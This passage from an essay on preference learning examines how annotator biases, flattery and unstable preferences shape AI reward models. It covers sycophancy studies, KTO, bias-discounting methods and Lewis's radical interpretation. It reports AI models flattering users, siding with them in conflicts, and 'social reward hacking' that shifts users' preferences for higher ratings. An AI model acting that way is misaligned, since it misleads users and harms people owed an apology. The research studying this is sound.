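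Ibrahim and colleagues treat a correct answer as the user's real interest, which is hard to dispute when someone asks about a medical emergency. The Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". Correctness is a less complete standard for a sad person who wants company more than information, and the main experiments did not measure whether anyone felt better.

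The study also provides only indirect evidence about feedback. The researchers trained the models to be warm using examples, so annotators' feelings played no part. They suggest that raters who reward warmth over correctness may be one source of the trade-off, but they didn't test this. They also note that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice.

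### What flattery does to the person flattered

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the users themselves in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first compared answers from 11 models with human answers, and found that the models' answers endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of these posts, but the models' answers sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

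The researchers then ran three experiments. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a flattering or a disapproving model. All of them rated how right they felt, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The differences between the flattered and unflattered groups were:

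| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The flattered groups also rated the replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return for similar advice. A reward model trained on those quality ratings would therefore score the replies that made people less willing to apologise higher.

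The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. So the figures don't show how much of each difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. They also come from a single session and measure people's intentions, not their later actions.

Cheng and colleagues treat admitting fault and repairing the relationship as good for the user, or at least as what sound judgement would recommend. In the imagined conflicts, this standard is based on the votes of Reddit readers. Their norms may not be universal, though the researchers got similar results using other people's judgements. The standard is less well supported in the live chats, where each person's conflict only resembled one of the researchers' examples, so some participants may have been in the right. For someone who has spent years apologising to a bullying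 brother, being less willing to apologise could be an improvement.

### When the system changes the feelings

All four ways of scoring the frightened rating began with a calm score, which assumes that the annotator's ordinary preferences don't change. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue that they do change, especially when people use an assistant for a long time and come to feel they have a relationship with it. The interaction can change both what a person wants and how they judge the system. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning an AI system with a person's goals while allowing for the way the person and the system influence each other.

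Suppose a new user rates frank advice at 6 and flattering advice at 5. After three months with a flattering assistant, he rates frank advice at 3 and flattering advice at 7. He is calm and sincere both times. A learner that uses his latest ratings will infer that he wants flattery, although the assistant may have created that preference. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's example of manipulative advertising, but here the change could happen without anyone planning it.

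Kirk and colleagues call one form of this "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to change a person's preferences and perceptions. The system does this to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term well-being. They quote a blogger who described himself as "emotionally hijacked" after he chatted with an AI character for hours without breaks and became attached to it. He had not expected or wanted to fall in love with it, but he would presumably have rated the conversations highly at the time.

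They describe three dilemmas that such relationships create. A system may have to choose between what a person wants now and what would benefit them later. It may help someone make decisions but weaken their ability to make their own choices. It may also relieve loneliness while making it easier to withdraw from other people. They approach these dilemmas using a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships.

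This gives designers a standard that doesn't depend on the latest ratings, but it is a theory of what is good for people, and designers who rely on it have to defend it as one. Kirk and colleagues also want systems to help users notice patterns they would not endorse on reflection. That leaves more of the decision to the user, though a long relationship with the system might also change what the user endorses. Their paper makes an argument and doesn't report an experiment, and they say researchers have done surprisingly little work on how AI systems change people's preferences. Most studies of how people respond to computers have used single sessions, as Cheng and colleagues' did.

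### Whether comfort is a real preference

There is a strong case for counting comfort as part of a response's value. A widow might ask whether she should have called the ambulance sooner. She can't change what happened, and reassurance would relieve her distress without leading her into a bad decision. People value comfort from friends for the same reason, and they don't regard it as a mistake. Kirk and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companions can ease loneliness and may help prevent suicide. Cheng and colleagues themselves note that people get something of value from seeing themselves as generous and honourable. A designer who treats comfort as a bias and removes it from a rating would have to explain why the pleasure of reassurance counts for less than the pleasure of chocolate.

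The best argument against counting comfort as part of the value is that the comforted person's high rating may depend on a false belief. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in the second experiment flattery had a larger effect on those who thought the adviser was more objective. Someone who enjoys hearing that she was right usually wants to have been right. If the assistant would have said the same to anybody, it has given her only the appearance of what she wanted, much as the robot only appeared to its annotators to have grasped the object. Correcting her rating would then not require deciding that comfort is worthless.

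Flattering replies can also harm the other person in a conflict, who doesn't get to rate them. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. When participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

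Much of this conflict may be avoidable, because an answer can be warm without approving of what the user did. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, approval significantly affected how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends, but a warm tone did not. An assistant could therefore comfort someone about a quarrel and still suggest that she apologise. Training for warmth alone may not produce such an assistant, since the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained on warmer wording also became less accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of honest disagreement from skilled therapists, but they don't know whether either would work.

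A designer could test how much a rating depends on a false belief by telling annotators that the assistant takes everyone's side and asking them to rate its answers again. This differs from telling people that a reply came from an AI, which in Cheng and colleagues' second experiment lowered their trust and quality ratings but didn't change the effect of flattery on their judgement. If annotators' ratings fell once they knew about the flattery, the designer could treat the drop as the result of a mistake. If some still preferred the flattering answer, like the medical annotator who valued comfort, that would be good evidence that they really prefer it, but it wouldn't show that an assistant should satisfy that preference when someone else is owed an apology.

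## Which annotators' answers to correct, discount or obey

A designer may find that a false belief, a bias or a passing mood has shaped an annotator's answer. They must then choose whether to correct the answer, as Lang and Forré would for the people fooled by the robot hand, discount it by giving it less weight in training, or obey it by training on it as it stands.

Suppose a town council is training an assistant for residents, and 100 residents compare two answers to a question about speed limits. One answer recommends lowering the limit on residential streets, and the other recommends keeping it. Sixty prefer the second answer. Interviews show that 25 of them chose it only because they think a lower limit would delay ambulances by five minutes. The ambulance service's records suggest a delay of about 20 seconds.

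| What the council does with the 25 answers | Choices for a lower limit | Choices for the present limit |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys them | 40 | 60 |
| Discounts them completely | 40 | 35 |
| Corrects them | 65 | 35 |

The assistant will recommend the present limit only if the council obeys the 25 answers.

### Discounting answers that look biased

Horter and colleagues automate the discounting by lowering β for any comparison where a language model suspects a cognitive bias. If D is the probability it gives that a bias influenced the annotator's choice, then

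β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A choice with a 30% probability of bias therefore got a β of 0.95, and one with a 50% probability got 0.05.

Suppose four annotators answer the question about Linda. Three wrongly pick the feminist bank teller and each get a β of 0.05, while one correctly picks the bank teller and gets 0.95. The reward gap that best fits their choices puts the correct answer about 2.5 ahead. If β were 1 for everyone, the best fit would put the correct answer 1.1 behind, and a lower fixed β would put it further behind. If all four had picked the wrong answer, the wrong answer would come out ahead, however small their β values.

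D depends on the answer the annotator chose, so a statistician who avoids the bias has her answer counted at full weight. When the researchers based β only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, the trained model picked the right answer 9% of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. Basing β on the chosen answer raised this to 55%.

Those figures come from a set of 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, including anchoring, overconfidence, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. Only 21 of the questions were in the final test. The larger set has about 29,000 cases and covers 29 biases. Horter and colleagues left out a thirtieth, stereotyping, because they consider it a social bias and not a cognitive one. On this set, the model picked the least biased option 42% of the time before training. Afterwards, it did so at these rates:

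| Biased choices for each unbiased one in the training data | β fixed at 1 | β set for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The gains depended on how well the judging model recognised each bias. For the 21 biases where it was right more than 85% of the time, scores rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, they rose by at most one point.

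Horter and colleagues simulated the annotators by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. The tests therefore show that the method can recover an answer the researchers already considered right, but not that it can recover what real people want.

Several parties decide what counts as a mistake here. The creators of the question sets supplied the right answers or a measure of bias. The researchers use a language model to judge each choice, and they chose θ and k to make the results agree with the supplied answers. They acknowledge that letting a language model "determine truth despite explicit feedback" risks paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

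That defence works well for the question about Linda, where probability theory gives the answer. It is weaker for loss aversion, because experiments can show that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, but not that they are wrong to do so. The method might also miss the 25 residents, who may have reasoned correctly from a false belief about ambulances.

### Building the bias into the objective

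Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use some of the same psychology without treating it as an error to remove. They start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge risky prospects. In that theory, people compare an outcome z with a reference point z₀, and for a typical person its value is

(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain

−2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

The 2.25 represents loss aversion. If we ignore the theory's separate account of how people distort probabilities, this person would risk losing $100 on a bet with even chances of winning and losing only if they could win at least about $251.

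KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, adapts this curve to train language models on single answers that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable, for instance with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For a prompt x and an answer y, it calculates

r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

v = λ_D × σ(β × (r − z₀)) if the answer is desirable

v = λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r)) if it is undesirable

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is usually the version it started from, and σ(t) is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If training has doubled the probability of an answer, r is about 0.69. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's answers in general have drifted from the reference model's. In these formulas, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and doesn't describe the annotator's reliability. Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is the weight for the answer's label. This makes desirable answers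 more likely and undesirable ones less likely.

KTO's formula keeps prospect theory's reference point and its diminishing sensitivity to larger gains and losses. But Ethayarajh and colleagues set the weights that control loss aversion, λ_D and λ_U, to 1 by default, which turns loss aversion off. KTO in its usual form is therefore less opposed to Horter and colleagues' method than its name suggests. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas λ_U applies to every answer labelled undesirable, though Ethayarajh and colleagues expect these to be the same answers by the end of training.

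They also tried other weights. These are the scores of a model with λ_U fixed at 1:

| λ_D | Mathematics | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

A λ_D of 0.5 gives undesirable answers twice the weight of desirable ones, which is close to the 2.25 times more weight a typical person gives losses than gains. This setting did worse than equal weights on both tests, though slightly better on a separate programming test. These tests measure whether answers are correct, so they don't measure how strongly people dislike a bad reply.

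Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights according to the data and the task. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, they would set λ_D, the weight on each desirable example, between 10 and 15, so that desirable examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as undesirable ones. For a task like preventing toxic output, they suggest giving undesirable examples more weight instead. The designers therefore choose the system's loss aversion to suit its purpose, without measuring how loss-averse its users are.

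Later descriptions of KTO differ on this point. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect because people feel losses more strongly, but it sets both weights to 1 by default. *SLIME* (2026) presents the weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

KTO's results are now mainly of historical interest. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Replacing DPO with KTO raised one model's mathematics score from 40.0 to 53.5. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) later adapted the approach to safety in continuous control, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapted it to computer code. KTO originally left out prospect theory's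 distorted probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) added them to KTO, DPO and a third method in *Humanline*. They report that the new versions, even when trained on existing data, could match versions trained on freshly generated answers, and ran up to six times faster.

KTO also discounts some annotators' labels, though it has no judge of bias. Suppose an annotator likes an answer that has become very unlikely under the model, so that β × (r − z₀) is −5. The slope of σ there is about a fortieth of its value at zero, so her label has little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this helps if she clicked the wrong button. They also accept that KTO may ignore answers that are hard to learn but necessary, and an unusual taste could be lost this way.

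When annotators contradict each other, a KTO update with equal weights favours the majority's answer, which in the council's case is the sixty's. DPO can favour the forty's answer, but only if the starting model already gave it a much higher probability than the sixty's (about 58 times as high, with DPO's own β at 0.1). Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They also say that KTO's value function, which comes from gambles over money, is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

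KTO takes the labels as given, so whoever assigns them decides what counts as a good answer. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) labels doctors' original replies to patients as rejected and more soothing rewrites of them as preferred. The medical annotator in the earlier example picked the reassuring answer 73% of the time, but these labels favour the soothing version every time.

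### Answers that may express no preference

Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias may obscure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people sometimes have no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. Many had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

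They divide annotators' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. They would exclude it or reduce its weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They would ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution.
- A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or a careless reading. They would fix the task or screen the annotators.
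- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if it is not fully settled. They would train on it, and preserve disagreements between people who hold different ones.

To tell these apart, designers would ask annotators equivalent questions and measure the share of answers that stay the same. For a choice between two options, guessing would produce a share near one half. On a scale from 0 to 100, two ratings might count as the same if they are within 15 points of each other.

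| What the designer varies | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|
| The time of asking | A non-attitude |
| The wording of an equivalent question | A constructed preference |
| The order of the two options | Careless or low-effort answering |
| The question, within one area of values | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

Existing datasets contain few repeated questions, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. In 44 cases, an annotator gave clearly different ratings to an identical prompt and answer from the same model. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

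One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers took as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, because such an answer can seem balanced or evasive. They selected the 44 cases for inconsistency, so the cases can't show how common each type is.

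The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers judged three pairs of prompts to be equivalent, and on those pairs 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is not yet known whether filtering produces better reward models.

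A model of noisy choice treats someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for A, which a designer can train on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently. They object that the same 75% could come from which answer appeared first, and a noise model would not show the difference.

### What makes a preference genuine

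Ghafouri and colleagues' standard is that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit with their related attitudes. Researchers can measure all of these properties, but they have to make judgements of their own to apply the standard.

The rewording test requires someone to decide which differences in wording shouldn't matter. The researchers treated two prompts about security testing as equivalent. The first asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app without exploiting it. In the second, the user says they are studying security testing and asks for the steps. One annotator rated the first far more harmful, at 93 against 12. The difference may be arbitrary, or she may trust users more when they explain why they are asking. For pairs that were not equivalent, the researchers decided which prompt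 was worse, using criteria they thought most reasonable people would endorse.

They also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each item. For a reply to "Hello", they could think of none. They classified every inconsistency on greetings and similar small talk as a non-attitude, and they cite this as evidence for their classification. However, they had considered the type of content when they classified each case, so the pattern partly results from their method. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical.

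Stable answers can also be wrong or poorly considered. A person with a lifelong prejudice would pass all four tests, while someone who read about a subject and changed her mind would fail the test of stability over time. The tests miss differences in interpretation too. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both will look consistent, although they are answering different questions.

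Some constructed preferences may not reflect any settled preference, as Infante and colleagues suspected of Joe's choice between cake and fruit. As in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment with lotteries, a designer could show the annotator her two ratings of the reactor prompts and ask which one she stands by, so that she decides whether the difference in wording mattered. If she said she had no view, that would be a better reason to leave out her ratings than a low consistency score.

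### One disputed answer in three roles

Whether a designer may correct or exclude an answer also depends on why they asked for it. Coyne finds all three of his roles for annotators (extension, evidence and authority) in existing work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to "our preferences", and tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. He lists KTO among the works that start from preference data as given and so fit any of the roles.

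The council could give its 100 residents any of these roles:

| Role | A question that fits it | May the council correct the belief about ambulances? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits the council's policy? | Yes, freely |
| Evidence about facts | How long would ambulances be delayed? | Yes, if it has better evidence |
| Evidence about local opinion | Which answer would most residents prefer? | No, if it wants to know their present opinion |
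| Authority | Which answer should the assistant give? | No, but it may inform residents before they choose |

If the residents are there to apply the council's judgement, the council can replace all 25 answers without finding out what anyone believed. It could also replace an answer from someone who had the facts right.

If the 25 annotators are supplying evidence about delays, the council needs a reason to disregard their estimates, and the ambulance records provide one. But if one of them drives an ambulance and says the records leave out the worst streets, her estimate might be more accurate than the records.

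Local opinion is also a matter of evidence, but here the false belief is part of what the council is measuring. If 60% of residents want to keep the limit, 60% is the correct result, even if some of them want it for a bad reason. Correcting the 25 answers would give the council an estimate of what residents would think if they were better informed. That may be more useful to know, but the council shouldn't report it as what residents think now.

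If the residents have authority, the council has asked them to decide. Coyne says that overriding annotators when they deviate, or training them on examples of the answers the designers want, destroys the independence that authority requires. Publishing the ambulance records before residents choose seems compatible with that independence, because residents can ignore the figures. If the 25 then change their minds, the lower limit wins by 65 to 35; otherwise, the council has to accept the residents' choice.

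The roles also determine who may take part. A council that wants evidence about delays could reasonably exclude people whose estimates change every time it asks. If the residents have authority, excluding those whose answers change would be more like taking the vote away from undecided people. The council might still reject answers from people who plainly hadn't read the question. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter would be harder to justify for a panel with authority over what counts as harmful, because it would tend to remove the more lenient members.

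Coyne warns against claiming one role while using another. If the council discounted the 25 answers and then announced that residents had chosen the lower limit, it would appear to have shared responsibility for a decision it made alone. He suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

### Objections to the three roles

Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmful. Coyne argues that many of these questions are so open that answering them is closer to making a decision than to giving evidence, so annotators could sometimes have authority. He thinks a lone annotator would have none, but a random or representative group could have some if the designers agreed to it. He admits that this agreement is seldom explicit. Most existing groups of annotators also don't represent the public, so on his account few of them could claim authority today.

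The roles may also be hard to keep apart. A resident's choice about the speed limit depends on both her estimate of delays and how much she values quiet streets, and she may not know how much each contributed. Coyne's remedy of splitting annotation into parts costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each part counts. He says designers can settle this by choosing a role for that question too, but then somebody has to decide which role to choose.

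Giving people authority over an answer can also conflict with accuracy. Coyne would let a representative group decide whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, although he accepts that the question has a factual answer. A critic could object that no vote should remove a plain fact from an assistant's answers. In the speed-limit case, residents could choose the recommendation while the assistant still gives the delay as 20 seconds. That compromise is impossible when the vote is about whether to state the fact at all.

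The choice of role also depends on disputed philosophical views. Coyne recommends the evidence role where an independent standard exists, and extension or authority where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter. Designers who think there are objective facts about harm will want evidence from the best-informed judges, while those who think there are none may prefer a representative vote. The two groups would then treat the same annotator's false belief differently, even though they agree it is false.

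The most serious difficulty is that the designers choose the annotators' role. A council that dislikes the residents' decision can say that it only wanted their opinion, and a company can do the same with its annotators. Coyne answers a similar objection by pointing out that governments create independent agencies to supervise themselves. Those agencies usually have a legal basis that a government can't quietly withdraw, whereas a company could replace its panel without telling anyone. The residents' authority would be more secure if the council announced before the vote that the result would bind it, and published the count afterwards.

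## Whether these assumptions are value judgements or ordinary hypotheses

The council plainly made a value judgement when it chose whether residents would advise it or decide for themselves. It is less clear whether a designer makes one earlier, when working out what a resident believes and wants. One view is that the assumptions this step needs are only hypotheses about people, which researchers can test like any others. Some philosophers of mind would call them rules that anyone must follow to interpret another person. Critics of preference-based alignment think they are substantive values that designers have failed to state. Another approach tries to make the question unimportant by looking for actions that turn out well under every explanation that fits the evidence.

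### The case for ordinary hypotheses

Every science has rival theories that fit its data equally well. For example, no observation of the planets could rule out that angels push them along exactly the paths general relativity predicts. Astronomers ignore this possibility, and nobody calls that a value judgement. For the same sort of reason, a psychologist could dismiss the idea that the umbrella woman wants to get wet but always acts against her wishes.

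Engineers face a similar problem when they model a machine from its inputs and outputs. They often pick a class of models in advance and use the data to choose among them, as Evans and colleagues did with their short list of planners. If the list is bad, the models' predictions will fail and researchers can change the list. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that such a list depends on what psychologists currently know and may leave out important biases. It recommends models that derive people's errors from the limits on their thinking, which amounts to improving the psychology.

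Researchers can already test some of these assumptions when they set the rewards themselves, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. Outside the laboratory nobody knows the rewards, but researchers could compare different kinds of feedback from the same person. Suppose that, for each option,

choice score = want + error in choosing

approval score = want + error in approving

where the approval score records how she judges the choice afterwards. There are two measurements and three unknowns, so no single option reveals what she wants. Over many options, however, if the errors are unrelated to each other and to her wants, the covariance of the two scores equals the variance of the wants. If each score has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 6, then 60% of the variation in each score comes from what she wants and the rest is error.

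This calculation assumes that whatever the two scores share is a preference. A prejudice that affects both her choices and her approval would count as something she wants. An appetite that she acts on but never approves of afterwards, like the lunch-goer's taste for doughnuts at the counter, would count as error. Whether an influence appears in one score or both is a question of fact, but the answer can't by itself justify the rule that an influence on only one score is an error.

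### Labelling the parts of a mind

Brain data contain more information than behaviour does, but Armstrong argues that they reveal a person's reward function only after somebody has specified which part of the brain's processing counts as the reward.

Suppose an engineer has a robot's complete program, but its parts have meaningless names. Modules X and Y both receive observations and send signals to module Z, which moves the robot's limbs. The engineer could label X "beliefs" and Y "preferences", or swap the labels without changing the diagram. She could also treat X and Y as mere wires and call everything else an action selector, which reproduces Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among programs that produce the same behaviour, but a poor guide for choosing how to label their parts.

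More conditions would narrow the choice. People's preferences usually change more slowly than their beliefs, so if an hour of new observations changes X greatly and Y barely, Y is the better candidate for the preferences. This condition is a factual generalisation, or perhaps part of what the word "preference" means. Armstrong would also let people label particular behaviours as biases, which is closer to a value judgement. He thinks it is an open question whether a few such conditions and labels would be enough for a learner to work out the rest, or whether beliefs, biases and preferences are too entangled.

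The brain may also have no separate module for preferences. A country's inflation rate is real, but economists calculate it from millions of prices rather than finding it in any one place. If preferences are like this, researchers would need a formula for computing them from brain activity, and choosing the formula would raise the labelling problem again.

A person's model of himself is more promising evidence. Suppose the chocolate bidder expects to bid €40 whatever number the announcer mentions, and plans next week's budget accordingly. When he learns that the number affects him, he pays the announcer to keep quiet. He treats the number as interference, and Armstrong thinks we can justifiably call its effect a bias here. The learner still needs the rule that a person's model of his own values is authoritative, though people are sometimes wrong about themselves and often change their minds.

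### Interpreting anyone at all

The philosopher David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves and what reaches his senses. The interpreter does not yet know what Karl believes, wants or means. Lewis asked what would determine the answers, and proposed six principles. Two of them connect the physical facts with Karl's beliefs and desires:

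- **Rationalization:** the interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does, so that his action has the highest expected utility or ties for it.
- **Charity:** the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, allowing for errors that his evidence and training would explain.

Together these principles deal with all the strange explanations of the umbrella woman:

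| Explanation | Rationalization | Charity |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to stay dry, forgets when late | mostly satisfied | satisfied |
| Wants nothing | satisfied, because every action ties for best | violated |
| Wants to do exactly what she does | satisfied | violated |
| Hates everything she does | violated | violated |
| Wants to get wet, acts against her wishes | violated | violated |

Rationalization alone would favour the explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, because the sensible explanation includes a lapse. But Lewis requires only an approximate fit, so the interpreter can accept a little forgetfulness if that makes her desires more believable.

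An interpreter could also apply charity to the wife who insured against her husband's paralysis, by asking what someone with her evidence about his illness would normally believe. If that evidence all pointed to a poor chance of recovery, the interpreter would ascribe to her a low probability of recovery and a large stake. This would misrepresent a wife who was more hopeful than her evidence warranted.

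Lewis thought that principles like these partly define what beliefs and desires are. On his view, states that had nothing to do with Karl's evidence or actions would not be beliefs and desires. The theory also includes the empirical claim that nearly every human being has states that fit the principles. If he was right, a designer who assumes that people mostly pursue what they want is using the word "want" correctly, and her assumption adds no value judgement and carries little risk of being false.

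### Does charity require a view of what is good?

Both principles contain standards, but we can use a standard to predict someone without endorsing it. A chess player can predict her opponent's moves by asking which ones are good, even if she thinks chess is a waste of time. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023), a defence of Lewis, quotes a letter in which Lewis called the distinction between rational and irrational "descriptive!". In everyday psychology, we sort actions into more and less rational ones and then predict that people will be at least somewhat rational.

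The part of Charity that concerns desires is harder to defend in this way. Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wanted the interpreter to find Karl "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Taken literally, this would make an interpreter who thinks revenge is wrong reluctant to conclude that anybody wants it. Lewis more carefully requires only that Karl's desires and ours come from roughly the same basic values, once we allow for different beliefs. Even those values may differ a little, for example if Karl has learned to like raw eel.

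Elliott emphasises Lewis's later writing, in which the limits on basic desires serve mainly to choose between interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis's example of an unintelligible desire is wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake. A desire for revenge is intelligible, so an interpreter can attribute it to someone and still condemn it. On this version, interpreters need a view of what people are like, but not of what is good.

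In practice, interpreters judge what is intelligible partly by their own values. If a woman refuses food every Friday, a secular interpreter may conclude that she is dieting and a religious one that she is fasting. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, observe that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each interpret the same person differently if they relied on ordinary charity. The same could happen if designers from one culture wrote the belief model for annotators from another. Lewis accepted that interpreters go by their own opinion of what Karl ought to think and want, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But interpreters could improve on their initial opinion by asking the woman or studying her religion.

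McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that ascribing beliefs requires charity. He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's sense, traditional doubts about whether we know anything about the external world or other minds could not arise, a result he considers absurd. His argument is against charity about beliefs, so a modest presumption about what people tend to want could survive it.

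### What realists say

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, arguments that began with W. V. Quine lead to the conclusion that there is no unique correct way to determine what people mean and believe. If so, and if two interpretations satisfy every principle equally well, a designer who picked one would not be discovering anything, and more data would not settle the choice.

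Realists reply that beliefs and desires are inner states that cause behaviour, so an interpretation can fit everything a person does and still be false. Elliott argues that Lewis is a realist, although many readers have attributed to him a view closer to Davidson's, that having a belief is just a matter of being interpretable in a certain way. On Elliott's reading, a state counts as a desire for fame because of what it typically causes in human beings, even if it has unusual effects in Karl. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had first stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way".

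This affects what a reward learner could find out. A completely paralysed patient behaves the same whatever he wants, so his policy doesn't reveal what he wants. But if his brain is in the state that makes other people cry out and pull away, a realist of Lewis's kind can say that he is in pain. This partly answers Armstrong, because a state's typical role across many people gives researchers a reason to label it one way rather than another. They still have to specify the role, and everyday psychology may describe it too vaguely to decide close cases.

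*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* favours "structural realism", which helps to show which differences between interpretations matter to a realist. Suppose we replace each of the wife's probabilities p with 9p + 1, so that 90% becomes 9.1 and 10% becomes 1.9. With a suitable change to the formula for expected utility, the new numbers predict the same bets. Structural realists count this as the same belief on a different scale, like a temperature converted to Fahrenheit. Replacing a 90% belief and equal stakes with a 10% belief and a stake of 81 also leaves her bets unchanged, but it changes which outcome she thinks more likely, so structural realists say the two descriptions are of different minds. Constructivists, who treat probabilities as a way of representing preferences, see no real difference between them.

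Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume realism, so they accept that there is a fact about what Karl believes, but they doubt that an interpreter could discover it from the physical facts using existing decision theory. They argue that any such attempt will leave several interpretations possible, fail to apply to ordinary people, or need information that the interpreter can't have. For example, a preference for tea over coffee is already a psychological state, so an interpreter who begins with preferences has assumed part of the answer. Elliott's account contains a reply to two of these points. It requires only near-enough rationality, which ordinary people have, and it works out a person's options, experiences, beliefs and desires together, without taking any of them as given. But Elliott also says that Lewis only sketched the principles, so nobody could yet apply them to an annotator.

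### Values from outside the preferences

A complete list of a smoker's desires would include both his craving and his wish to quit. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ranking mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, because all of these affect what people choose. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure.

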